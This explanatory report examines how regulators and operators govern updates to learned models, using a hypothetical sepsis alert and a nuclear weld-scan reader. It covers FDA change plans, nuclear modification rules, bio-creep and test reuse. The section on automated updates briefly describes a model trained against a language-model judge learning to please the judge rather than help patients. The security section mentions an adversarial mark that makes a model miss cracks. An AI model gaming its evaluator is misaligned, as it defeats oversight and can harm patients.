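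Without a predetermined change control plan, the maker of a Class II device generally needs new clearance from the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, as retraining often could. These plans are meant to avoid a new application each time. *AEGIS* points out that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, so they change only when the maker releases a new version. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* makes the models sound more changeable than this when it justifies the plans by the way AI models evolve as they receive new data.

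FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which keeps the main structure of the 2024 edition. A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists the changes the maker intends to make, which should be few, specific and testable. It also states how often updates will come, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

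The modification protocol explains how the maker will produce and check each change. For the sepsis alert, it might include:

| Part of the protocol | Possible content |
|---|---|
| **Data** | Test records from hospitals that supplied no training data, with two doctors applying a named definition of sepsis |
| **Retraining** | Once a year, or when monitoring finds drift, with no change to the list of inputs |
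| **Testing** | Fewer false alerts, sensitivity no more than three percentage points below the original 80%, and a minimum for each group of patients |
| **Release** | A new version number, notes for users, monitoring, and conditions for returning to the old version |

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, and the combined effect of all of them.

A plan cannot include changes to what the device is for. It generally cannot include changes to the patients or conditions the device covers either, although the FDA may allow exceptions, such as use with additional equipment. Automatic updates are possible in principle, and the FDA suggests that makers set firm limits on them. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

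### Retraining the sepsis alert under a plan

Suppose the maker retrains the alert to reduce false alarms. It would go through these steps:

1. **Check that the plan lists the change.** Retraining on more records of the same kind is on the list. If the new version could also predict sepsis a day ahead, the maker could not advertise this without a new application. The FDA gives nearly the same example, with software that detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable.
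2. **Follow the protocol.** This may be impossible if doctors have adopted a new definition of sepsis since the approval. In another of the agency's examples, the maker of ventilator software has to use a different standard for the right answers from the one in its protocol, and therefore needs a new application.
3. **Test the new version.** Suppose it detects 79% of 3,000 test cases. The 95% confidence interval is about 77.5% to 80.5%, which is entirely above the 77% limit, so it passes. With only 1,000 test cases, the interval would start at 76.5% and the same 79% would fail.
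4. **Release and monitor it.** The maker updates the instructions, tells the hospitals what has changed and records the evidence in its own quality system.

A plan works well at the second step when the patients or equipment have changed, but it may not cover a new definition of the disease, which is also a good reason to retrain.

If the share of patients without sepsis who were wrongly flagged fell from 10% to 8%, the hospitals would get 940 fewer false alerts a year and miss 30 more sepsis cases. The three-point margin would have allowed up to 90 more missed cases. So when the FDA approves the plan, it accepts both the test method and the possibility of more missed sepsis cases in exchange for fewer false alerts.

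If the new version misses a criterion, the maker must record the failure and keep that version off the market. The maker may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that something unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file, caused the failure. Releasing the update anyway would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or go to court. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) says that companies must make the changes exactly as planned.

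### Few devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Fifteen of those 28 were radiology devices. A later research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, covering 2023 to 2025, also found that most makers do not use PCCPs. Dabek and colleagues call this a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*.

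That may be too harsh for the early years. The final guidance appeared only in December 2024, so makers of the 2024 devices had to work from a draft. Some may also have had no updates in mind. A plan is useful only if a company can predict its changes a year or more ahead and is willing to commit to criteria it might later miss.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained it under one such plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the new version could not do meaningfully worse than the old one in any of the subgroups tested. Keeping the original targets is a sensible precaution,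 because a maker that compared each version only with the last could lose a little accuracy with every update.

### The American test for nuclear plants

Nuclear licensees constantly replace pumps, rewrite procedures and update software, and the NRC does not approve every change. Under the rule 10 CFR 50.59, a licensee may change the plant or procedures described in its safety analysis report without prior approval unless the change alters the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. Four of these criteria cover more than minimal increases in the frequency of accidents, the likelihood of equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. The others cover:

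- a new type of accident
- a malfunction with a new result
- a change to the design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material
- a departure from the approved methods of safety analysis.

The criterion on malfunctions is hard to apply to a learned model. If nobody can estimate how likely the model is to fail, nobody can calculate whether an update has increased that likelihood more than minimally.

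However, the criterion concerns an increase, so the licensee may be able to compare two versions without knowing the exact failure rate of either. Suppose the old weld reader missed 10 of 100 test flaws and the new one misses 8. That is mildly encouraging, but if the old version also missed only four of those eight, the new version misses four that the old one found. An inspector who has learned which flaws the old model tends to miss would now be looking in the wrong places. For a protective function that may fail only once in 10 million demands, no realistic comparison would reveal even a tenfold increase.

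Another way is to assume the worst about the model and calculate how well the plant's other protections would prevent core damage. Suppose one missed flaw in 1,000 leads to a broken weld, and the plant's safety systems fail to cope with one break in 1,000. If the model and inspector together missed one flaw every 20 years, the reactor core would be damaged about once in 20 million years. If an update left the model unable to find any flaws, and the inspector still found nine in ten, core damage would occur about once in 2 million years. The licensee could calculate this without a failure probability for the model, but would need good evidence that the inspector's performance did not depend on the model.

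In July 2026 the NRC proposed to accept calculations of this kind. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let a licensee use changes in the estimated frequency of core damage, and of large early releases of radioactive material, to show that an increase was no more than minimal. The licensee would need a risk model that fully covers the change and that the NRC accepted in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve defence in depth and safety margins. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

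This would help with only some learned models. A plant's risk model is unlikely to include a program that reads weld scans, and adding one would mean choosing a failure probability for it or assuming that it always fails. An update that did not raise the calculated risk could still weaken defence in depth, for example by making the model miss the same flaws as the inspector.

The weld reader might not reach this test at all. A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.55a, makes engineering codes for inspecting reactor components binding, and 50.59 gives way where another rule has more specific criteria for a change. At an American site, a retraining would go roughly like this:

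1. The licensee checks whether inspection with the new version still satisfies the code. If the code requires a new qualification test, the model has to pass it.
2. If the new version cannot satisfy the code, the licensee asks the NRC to authorise an alternative. It has to show that quality and safety would still be acceptable, or that following the code would cause hardship without a compensating benefit.
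3. If the safety analysis report relies on the weld reader in some other way, the licensee applies the eight criteria to that part of the change and keeps a written record of its reasoning.

### Britain's Licence Condition 22

Licence Condition 22 of a British nuclear site licence requires the licensee to have its own arrangements for controlling any modification that may affect safety. Licence Condition 1 defines modifications broadly, including alterations to plant, operations and safety cases. ONR's *LC22*, an April 2026 guide for inspectors, adds changes to safety-related software. Retraining a safety-related model would therefore count as a modification, even if the rest of the program stayed the same.

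The licensee grades each modification by what could happen if people planned it badly or carried it out badly. ONR's guide describes four typical categories:

| Category | Worst plausible result of a bad change | Usual scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| **1 or A** | A substantial increase in radiological risk, such as a dose above 5 millisieverts off site | Thorough analysis and usually ONR's approval beforehand |
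| **2 or B** | A significant but less serious increase, mainly on the site | An updated safety case, with ONR informed |
| **3 or C** | A minor hazard inside a building | The licensee's own process, normally without ONR |
| **4 or D** | No effect on nuclear safety | The licensee's own process |

Five millisieverts is about two years of natural background radiation in Britain. The grading normally assumes that no safety system or person steps in. This avoids the difficulty with the American criterion, because the licensee can judge how bad a failure would be without estimating how often it would happen. But it also makes small updates burdensome. Without protection, a missed flaw in a reactor's cooling system could lead to a serious release, so even a modest retraining of the weld reader could fall into the top category.

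ONR allows limited credit for proven safety systems that the modification clearly does not affect and that need no further human action. The licensee might therefore argue that the emergency cooling system brings the retraining down to category 2. It probably could not claim credit for the inspector, because that would rely on further human action.

At a British site, the same retraining might proceed as follows:

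1. The licensee describes the change, grades it and enters it in a register, which helps to reveal conflicts with other work on the plant.
2. Engineers retest the model and revise the safety case. Independent reviewers examine both, and for a higher category so does the site's nuclear safety committee.
3. ONR approves or consents to the change where its category or the licence arrangements require it.
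4. During one shutdown, the new version runs without affecting any decisions while inspectors continue to use the old one. If the results are good, inspectors use it during the next shutdown.
5. The licensee updates training and procedures before normal use, then confirms that the installed version is the one that it assessed.

ONR can require the licensee to get its consent before moving from one stage of a modification to the next, and it can halt a modification that has already started. The licensee may cover several stages with one "master" proposal, but it may not split a serious change into small pieces so that each gets a lower grade. The ban on splitting matters for learned models because a series of modest retrainings can add up to a very different model.

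### Two tests in the European Union

A device maker in the EU has to check a change against two separate rules. Under device law, a "significant change" to a certified device may require a new assessment by its notified body. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in that assessment are exempt.

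*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification" in device law, which controls changes mainly through the maker's quality system and the notified body's oversight. It also notes that the AI Act does not specify how detailed the description of a planned change must be. A maker could write "periodic retraining on new data" and not know whether that was enough.

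Today, the maker of the retrained sepsis alert would ask its notified body whether the change was significant. Once the AI Act's duties for devices apply, the maker would also have to check whether its original documents covered the retraining. The update could then be exempt from a new assessment under the AI Act but still need one as a medical device. If a hospital retrained the alert itself and this counted as a substantial modification, the hospital would take on a provider's legal duties.

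The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to add predetermined change control plans to device law, which would remove much of this mismatch. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome the idea but consider it a partial solution. Plans cover changes a maker can foresee, but some models could learn continuously or search databases that other people update. Freyer and colleagues add that in the United States a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. One author works for the device maker Philips, which has an interest in easier updates, but the limitation is real regardless.

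For the weld reader, the national nuclear regulator's rules on modifications would apply first. The AI Act would add its own test only if the weld reader counted as high-risk, which is uncertain.

### Could a nuclear regulator approve updates in advance?

The other half of the NRC's proposal comes close to this. Currently, a licensee generally needs a licence amendment to use a new method in its safety analysis unless the NRC has already approved the method for that purpose. Under the proposal, the NRC would instead approve the licensee's process for checking new methods. The process would have to test whether a program does its calculations correctly, compare its predictions with real data, and estimate how wrong those predictions could be. If a new method passed, the licensee could use it without asking the NRC again.

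The agency cites the FDA as the most prominent example of a regulator moving in this direction. It would approve a separate process for each method, because reactors and methods differ too much for a single process to cover them all. It expects new reactor designs to benefit most, because their developers start with little data and could improve their methods as the plant runs.

A learned model that predicts fuel temperatures for a safety analysis might qualify. The weld reader would not, because it examines the plant and is not a method of safety analysis. Licence Condition 22 is more adaptable, because a licensee could write a master proposal for a series of retrainings, with the data, tests and limits fixed at the start. However, ONR's guide does not discuss learned models.

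The main objection to all such plans is that the regulator approves a process before anyone has seen what it produces. With ordinary equipment, a good process gives a fairly predictable product, but retraining a model can fix one error and create another that nobody thought to test for. If the sepsis alert's plan set no minimum performance for pregnant women, a version that had become useless for them could meet every criterion, though a reviewer who read the full results might notice the problem.

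Supporters can reply that regulators seldom rerun a maker's tests. Under an FDA plan, the maker must still produce the same evidence it would have sent with a new application and keep it on file, but no outside reviewer reads it before release. That loss is smaller than the objection suggests, though it may be important for a learned model.

Automation could make the objection stronger. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers makers that use a language model as a judge to choose between possible updates. A model trained to score well with the judge may learn what the judge rewards rather than what helps patients. The FDA's guidance sets no standard for how good such a judge must be, and its August 2026 discussion paper does not specify what evidence a change chosen in this way would need. *When evaluation becomes intervention* proposes an independent clinical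 evaluation of each such update, which seems right even though it would take up some of the time that a plan saves.

The objection matters less when hospitals or plants would notice a bad update quickly. If a new version of the sepsis alert detected only 75% of cases, the hospitals could expect to notice in about seven weeks and return to the old one. A similar decline in the weld reader could go unnoticed for decades at a single site. An advance plan is therefore much easier to defend for the alert than for the weld reader.

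For the weld reader, the licensee and ONR could agree on the data, tests and criteria in advance, but still hold each update until ONR or an independent inspection body had examined the results. Licence Condition 22 already allows for such holds. The licensee would still have to wait for this check, but it would not have to argue about which tests count every time it updated the model.

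## How updates weaken the evidence for safety

Suppose the licensee retrains the hypothetical weld reader after it has found 29 flaws in a row. Those detections took six years to collect, but they are evidence about the old version, and the new one has no record of its own. Keeping the old version is also risky, because of drift.

Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, a good operating record counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, object that this throws away useful information. They accept that a small change can make a system much less reliable, but argue that this is rare and that the old record should therefore count as somewhat weaker evidence, although it is difficult to calculate how much weaker.

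### How much of the old evidence carries over

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out an answer for a protection system that someone replaces with a supposedly better one. Let p be the old system's known probability of failure on demand, and c the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. If the assessor is right, the new system fails with probability p at most. If the assessor is wrong, nothing limits how bad it could be, so the most cautious assumption is that it always fails. Before any tests of the new system, the worst case is therefore:

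P(failure) = c · p + (1 − c) · 1

| Old system fails | Certain the new one is no worse | 99% sure | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 10% | 10.9% | 19% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 1 time in 10 million | 0.00001% | 1% | 10% |

A small doubt about the new system matters more when the old one was more reliable. A 10% doubt nearly doubles the weld reader's miss rate of 1 in 10. For a reactor protection system that fails once in 10 million demands, the same doubt multiplies the failure rate by a million.

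Few systems fail every time, and a handful of tests can rule that out. In one example by Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case chance of failure starts at 11%, drops to 0.5% after ten successful tests, and is very close to 0.1% after 1,000. For the weld reader, ten straight detections would lower the 19% to about 10.3%. Those ten tests would take the site two years, and a version that misses exactly 1 flaw in 10 would have only a 35% chance of detecting all ten.

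In these examples, the worst case never falls below the old system's figure, however many tests the new system passes, because "no worse" always allows for the new system being exactly as bad as the old one. An assessor can get below that figure only with evidence that the old system may have been far better than stated, or even free of faults, which is implausible for a learned model.

Evidence from an old system does not always reduce the number of tests its replacement needs. In an illustrative example from Littlewood and colleagues, an assessor who was 90% confident that the new system improved on the old one needed 100,000 successful tests to support a failure probability of about 1 in 8,800. The standard formula, which ignores the old system, requires 40,394. An assessor who was certain of the improvement could support a probability of about 1 in 38,000 with 100,000 tests. The standard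 formula requires 175,000 tests for that probability. These comparisons are rough because the method that uses old evidence gives an average failure probability, while the standard formula gives a limit at 99% confidence.

They warn against treating beliefs about the old system as beliefs about the new one and then updating them with the new test results. This shortcut is too optimistic, although it seems cautious when the new system is certainly no worse than the old one. In one of their cases, after 100,000 successful tests, it gives a failure probability about a third of the cautious estimate.

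All of this depends on the value of c, which somebody has to justify. Salako and colleagues suggest using history, such as how often fixes to similar software have made it less reliable. A maker of learned models could count how many of its own past retrainings made a model worse. If one of five did, c would be about 80%, although five retrainings are too few for more than a rough estimate.

### New errors in a better model

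Suppose retraining raises the invented sepsis alert's sensitivity from 80% to 84%, so it detects 2,520 of the 3,000 cases a year instead of 2,400. Behind that net gain of 120, the new version could be detecting 240 cases that the old one would have missed and missing 120 that the old one would have detected.

Whether this helps patients depends on how many of the newly missed cases the nurses find. They found three in four of the cases the old version missed and overlooked the other 150 a year. The new version still misses 360 cases of the same kind, and at that rate the nurses would overlook 90 of them. It also misses 120 cases that the old version would have caught. If the nurses found fewer than half of these, they would overlook more than 150 patients a year in total, and the more accurate model would have made care worse. This could happen if the new misses were among patients for whom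 the nurses had learned to trust the alert.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this effect with a game. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They could accept its advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no reward. Marvin's errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as being wrong about blue squares.

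Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced new ones, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn the pattern of its errors. The game is much simpler than hospital work, and it also gave workers faster feedback. They found out after every round whether Marvin had been right, while a nurse may not learn about a missed case for days.

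Bansal and colleagues also measured how many of a model's correct answers are kept after retraining. When they trained a simple model on 5,000 examples instead of 200 to predict deaths in hospital, its area under the curve rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but it kept only 40% of the answers the old model had got right. This is an extreme case, since few makers would release a model trained on 200 patients. A small neural network on the same task kept 76%. The sepsis alert in the example causes a problem even though it keeps 2,280 of its 2,400 detections, or 95%.

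One remedy is to penalize the new model during training for errors on examples that the old model got right. A small penalty removed some of these errors with little loss of accuracy, but a large one made the new model noticeably less accurate.

Another remedy is to keep the old version running and flag whatever either version flags. Salako and colleagues give a similar example, in which engineers add a second safety monitor to an existing system. The pair can fail only where the old system already failed, so engineers can be very confident that it is no worse. Two weld readers used this way could not miss a flaw that the old one would have found. The drawback is more false alarms. If each version wrongly flags 5% of 600 scans, inspectors could have to check up to 60 false alarms instead of 30.

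### Small losses that add up

If a rule lets each new version be slightly worse than the last, the losses can add up to serious harm. If the rule allowed each update to lose two percentage points of sensitivity, ten updates could lower the sepsis alert's sensitivity from 80% to 60%. The alert would then miss 1,200 patients a year instead of 600, even though every update had passed its test.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep, because it can happen when they compare each new drug only with the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for medical software. A new version could lose up to five points of sensitivity or of specificity if it improved on the other measure. In one simulation, the maker's proposals slowly got worse. In another, they improved, then alternately declined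 and recovered. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version:

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare with the last approved version** | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| **Compare with the original version** | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| **Compare with every approved version** | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| **Never update** | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing each update with the original version prevents small declines from adding up to a large one, but can allow later improvements to be lost. The plan described earlier for the sepsis alert has this weakness because its limit is 77%, three points below the original. If one version reached 86%, the next could drop to 77% and still pass, missing 270 more patients a year. Comparing each update with every approved version avoids both problems, but the maker has to keep all of those versions and run them on the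 same new cases.

The stricter policy also delays good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the simulation under the stricter policy and 79.0% when the regulator approved everything, although both ended at about 80%.

More seriously, the protection assumes stable conditions. In a simulation where the better version kept changing, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model without updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, a 2020 paper on the same problem, points out that such methods control errors only if the data come from the same source throughout. But drift is one of the main reasons to update a model, so the protection is weakest when makers most need it. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could reassess the product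 thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals only in between. That seems sensible, since no formula in their paper could guarantee both safety and speed indefinitely.

### Reusing one test set

Good test cases are scarce, so makers are tempted to test each version on the same ones. Suppose a maker trains 20 candidates for the next sepsis alert, all with a true sensitivity of 80%, and tests them on the same 1,000 cases. If their errors were independent, the best candidate would score about 82.4% by chance. The maker would probably choose that one and report an improvement that did not exist.

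The harm grows if developers also learn from each result, because they can gradually fit the model to the quirks of the test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that two common techniques, cross-validation and the bootstrap, do not solve this, and proposes a test set that developers query through a protective program. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) notes that existing protections of this kind need very large datasets, which medicine rarely has.

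They prefer to tell the developer only whether each version passed. This leaks very little information, but the developer can still use the result to design the next version. Over ten pass-or-fail tests, the developer could have tested any of 1,023 different versions, depending on the results, and the simplest method divides the permitted error among all of them.

For the weld reader, suppose the licensee wants at most a 5% chance of ever passing a version that misses more than 1 flaw in 10, over ten updates. It requires each version to find every test flaw:

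| How the licensee tests ten versions | Flaws needed | Time for the site to have that many |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws for every version | 510 | 102 years |
| The same flaws, with all ten versions fixed in advance | 51 | 10 years |
| The same flaws, with each version designed after earlier results | 95 | 19 years |

Reuse with this protection therefore requires far fewer flaws than collecting new ones each time, but still more than three times the 29 needed to test one version. Developers also cannot train on flaws reserved for testing. Feng and colleagues reduce the number needed by passing on the unused error allowance when a version succeeds, and by accounting for how similar the versions are.

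Careless reuse of a test set also does less harm when the models are similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that models which make mostly the same errors give developers fewer chances to benefit from luck. If the scores of the 20 sepsis candidates had a correlation of 0.75, the best would score about 81.2% instead of 82.4%. This is reassuring for small retrainings, but less so when a maker replaces the whole model.

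### When the test data change too

A maker that collects new test cases for each version has a different problem, because a change in the score may come from the cases and not from the model. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, propose testing the old and new versions on both the old and new data. The authors work at the FDA, although the paper does not set policy. For the invented sepsis alert, the sensitivities might be:

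| | Old test records | New test records |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version** | 80% | 74% |
| **New version** | 76% | 79% |

Retraining raised sensitivity on the new records by five points, from 74% to 79%, a gain that Burgon and colleagues call learning. The old version's sensitivity had been six points lower on the new records than on the old ones (80 − 74). They call this drop potential, because it shows how much there was to regain. If the maker tested each version only on the records of its own time, sensitivity would appear to have fallen from 80% to 79%. Retention is the new version's performance on earlier data, here 76%. That is four points below the old version's 80%, which matters if the hospitals still admit many patients like those in the old records.

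Burgon and colleagues tested model updates on chest X-rays, gradually replacing images from one source with images from another. A model that could adjust all its parameters kept up with the change. When they let it adjust only its last layer, it still did well on old images but learned too little from new ones, and its performance fell. A maker therefore cannot ensure good performance just by making a model retain everything it has learned.

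Randomised trials are the most expensive evidence to renew. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing results from a trial of the old version when testing the new one. This is valid only if the two trials have similar patients and measurements, and doctors respond to both versions in the same way. The game with Marvin suggests that the last condition may fail, because people who encounter new errors may stop following good advice.

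### Patches that cannot wait

Security repairs are harder to schedule than planned retraining. Suppose someone discovers that a specially made scan file can give an intruder control of the computer that runs the hypothetical weld reader. The supplier quickly repairs the program that opens the files. The repair leaves the trained model unchanged but could affect its output, for instance by changing how the program rounds brightness values in each image.

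The licensee can check this without waiting for more flaws by running 10,000 stored scans through the old and repaired software on an isolated computer and comparing the answers. Nobody needs to know which answers are right. If every pair of answers matches, and the stored scans resemble future ones, the repair probably changes no more than about 3 answers in 10,000. Since nearly all of those scans show sound welds, the test should also include every scan on file that shows a flawed weld, and engineers should compare the model's scores as well as its yes-or-no answers.

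This shortcut does not work if the weakness is in the model itself. If attackers have found a small mark that makes the weld reader miss cracks, the developers may have to retrain it and start the tests again. In the meantime, the licensee can withdraw the model and have inspectors read every scan unaided. Nobody needs the weld reader between planned shutdowns, so the computer can stay off then.

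The hospitals have less time because, without the sepsis alert, nurses would overlook about 750 cases a year instead of 150. If the hospitals switched it off for the seven weeks needed to measure a five-point decline, nurses would overlook about 80 more patients. When a repair leaves the model unchanged, it would usually be safer to compare the old and repaired versions on stored records, install the repair the same day and then monitor the alert closely. If an attacker could alter patients' scores before the repair was ready, the hospitals might still have to switch the alert off until then.

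### Models that a vendor changes or retires

A company that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model may not be able to choose when the model changes. Vendors often replace these models within months and withdraw older versions within a few years. If a nuclear plant ran for another 20 years and its vendor withdrew each model after two years, the licensee would have to justify ten models in turn. A weld reader built on these models would encounter only about ten real flaws during each model's two years.

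A vendor may also alter a model without changing its name. The product's maker could detect some changes by sending the model the same questions every day. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, a different answer is a warning that it may have changed. A generative model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the maker would have to ask each question many times and look for a change in the pattern of answers.

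A contract could require the vendor to give notice of changes and to keep the old version available for longer than a retest takes. If the licensee runs a copy of the model on the plant's own computers, the vendor cannot switch it off, but the licensee would have to maintain ageing software and hardware itself, possibly without security patches.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI addresses part of this. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists limited visibility into other companies' models among the risks in the paper. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the device maker's own. The FDA proposes confidential master files, which a device maker could cite without seeing the model developer's trade secrets.

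Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what is in it without telling the drug company. But a new version of a language model can behave differently in ways that its developer has not noticed, whereas a capsule with the same recipe should behave much as it did last year. A master file would be most useful if it recorded every version and what had changed. Even then, a voluntary file would not require a vendor to keep an old model available. The idea is also untested, because no authorised device used generative AI as of September 2026.

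### Freeze, update in batches, run in shadow or keep learning

An operator that controls its own updates has four main options, some of which it can combine:

| Policy | What happens to the evidence | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Freeze:** never change the model unless there is a specific reason | It keeps accumulating for one version | The model becomes outdated |
| **Batches:** collect improvements and release them together | Each release needs new evidence | Many changes at once make a fault harder to trace |
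| **Shadow:** run the new version on real cases without using its answers | The new version builds a record before release | Staff do not act on its correct warnings |
| **Continuous learning:** let the model adjust itself in use | Test results always describe a past version | Nobody has tested the version in use |

**The sepsis alert.** A rough calculation suggests how often the hospitals should update it. Assume that the alert loses three percentage points of sensitivity a year through drift, and that a good update restores them. Also assume that one update in five makes the alert five points worse, and that the hospitals notice after seven weeks and go back to the old version. The expected number of extra missed cases a year would then be:

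| Updates a year | Missed because of drift | Missed because of bad updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 4 | 49 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| 12 | 4 | 48 | 52 |

With these numbers, three updates a year would be about right, and monthly updates would be slightly worse than annual ones. More frequent updates would be better if drift were faster, and less frequent ones if bad updates took longer to detect. The calculation leaves out the time nurses need to learn each version's errors, which is another reason not to update every month.

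Each update should first run in shadow, alongside the current version. The FDA is considering this method for generative AI devices, and it suits the sepsis alert because both versions assess the same patients. With the error limits used earlier for monitoring, the hospitals would need about 460 sepsis cases, or eight weeks, to confirm the improvement from 80% to 84%. If half the hospitals used the old version and half the new one, they would need about 2,280 cases, or nine months, because differences between patients would obscure the comparison.

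Those eight weeks would include about 18 cases that only the old version catches, enough for doctors to look for a pattern and warn the nurses. They would also include about 37 that only the new version catches. Nurses would overlook about nine of these, so a doctor outside the ward team should review the hidden warnings, as in the outage drills. Doctors also need to check whether those patients had sepsis, because the records could otherwise list their warnings as false alarms.

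Shadow running cannot show how nurses will respond to the new version. The maker could release it at one hospital first and monitor how nurses there respond before sending it to the others.

Continuous learning is a poor choice even with this many patients. The hospitals see about 58 sepsis cases a week, so if the model changed weekly, each version's measured sensitivity would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The hospitals could not distinguish a version that detects 80% of cases from one that detects 70% before the next one replaced it. Lenz points out that the FDA's quality rules require verification after a design change, which is hard to apply to a model that never stops changing. Releasing separate versions, as Burgon and colleagues assume, at least gives people a fixed model to test.

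The licensee should freeze the weld reader and retrain it only for a specific reason, such as new equipment, a security weakness or a type of crack that other sites have found it misses. The metal and scanners at one site change slowly, and the licensee usually knows when it has bought a new scanner or started using a new alloy. A bad update, however, could go unnoticed for decades.

The 20 sites that use the same model could pool their test flaws. Together they have about 100 flaws a year, so in about a year they could collect the 95 needed to test ten updates. One site alone would need 19 years. The sites would have to agree to keep the scans of those flaws away from the developers.

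Running the new version in shadow during one shutdown would provide little evidence about its sensitivity, because the site has only about five real flaws a year. Inspectors could still closely examine each scan on which the two versions disagree. For the first few shutdowns after the change, the licensee could keep both versions running and send inspectors every scan that either one flags.
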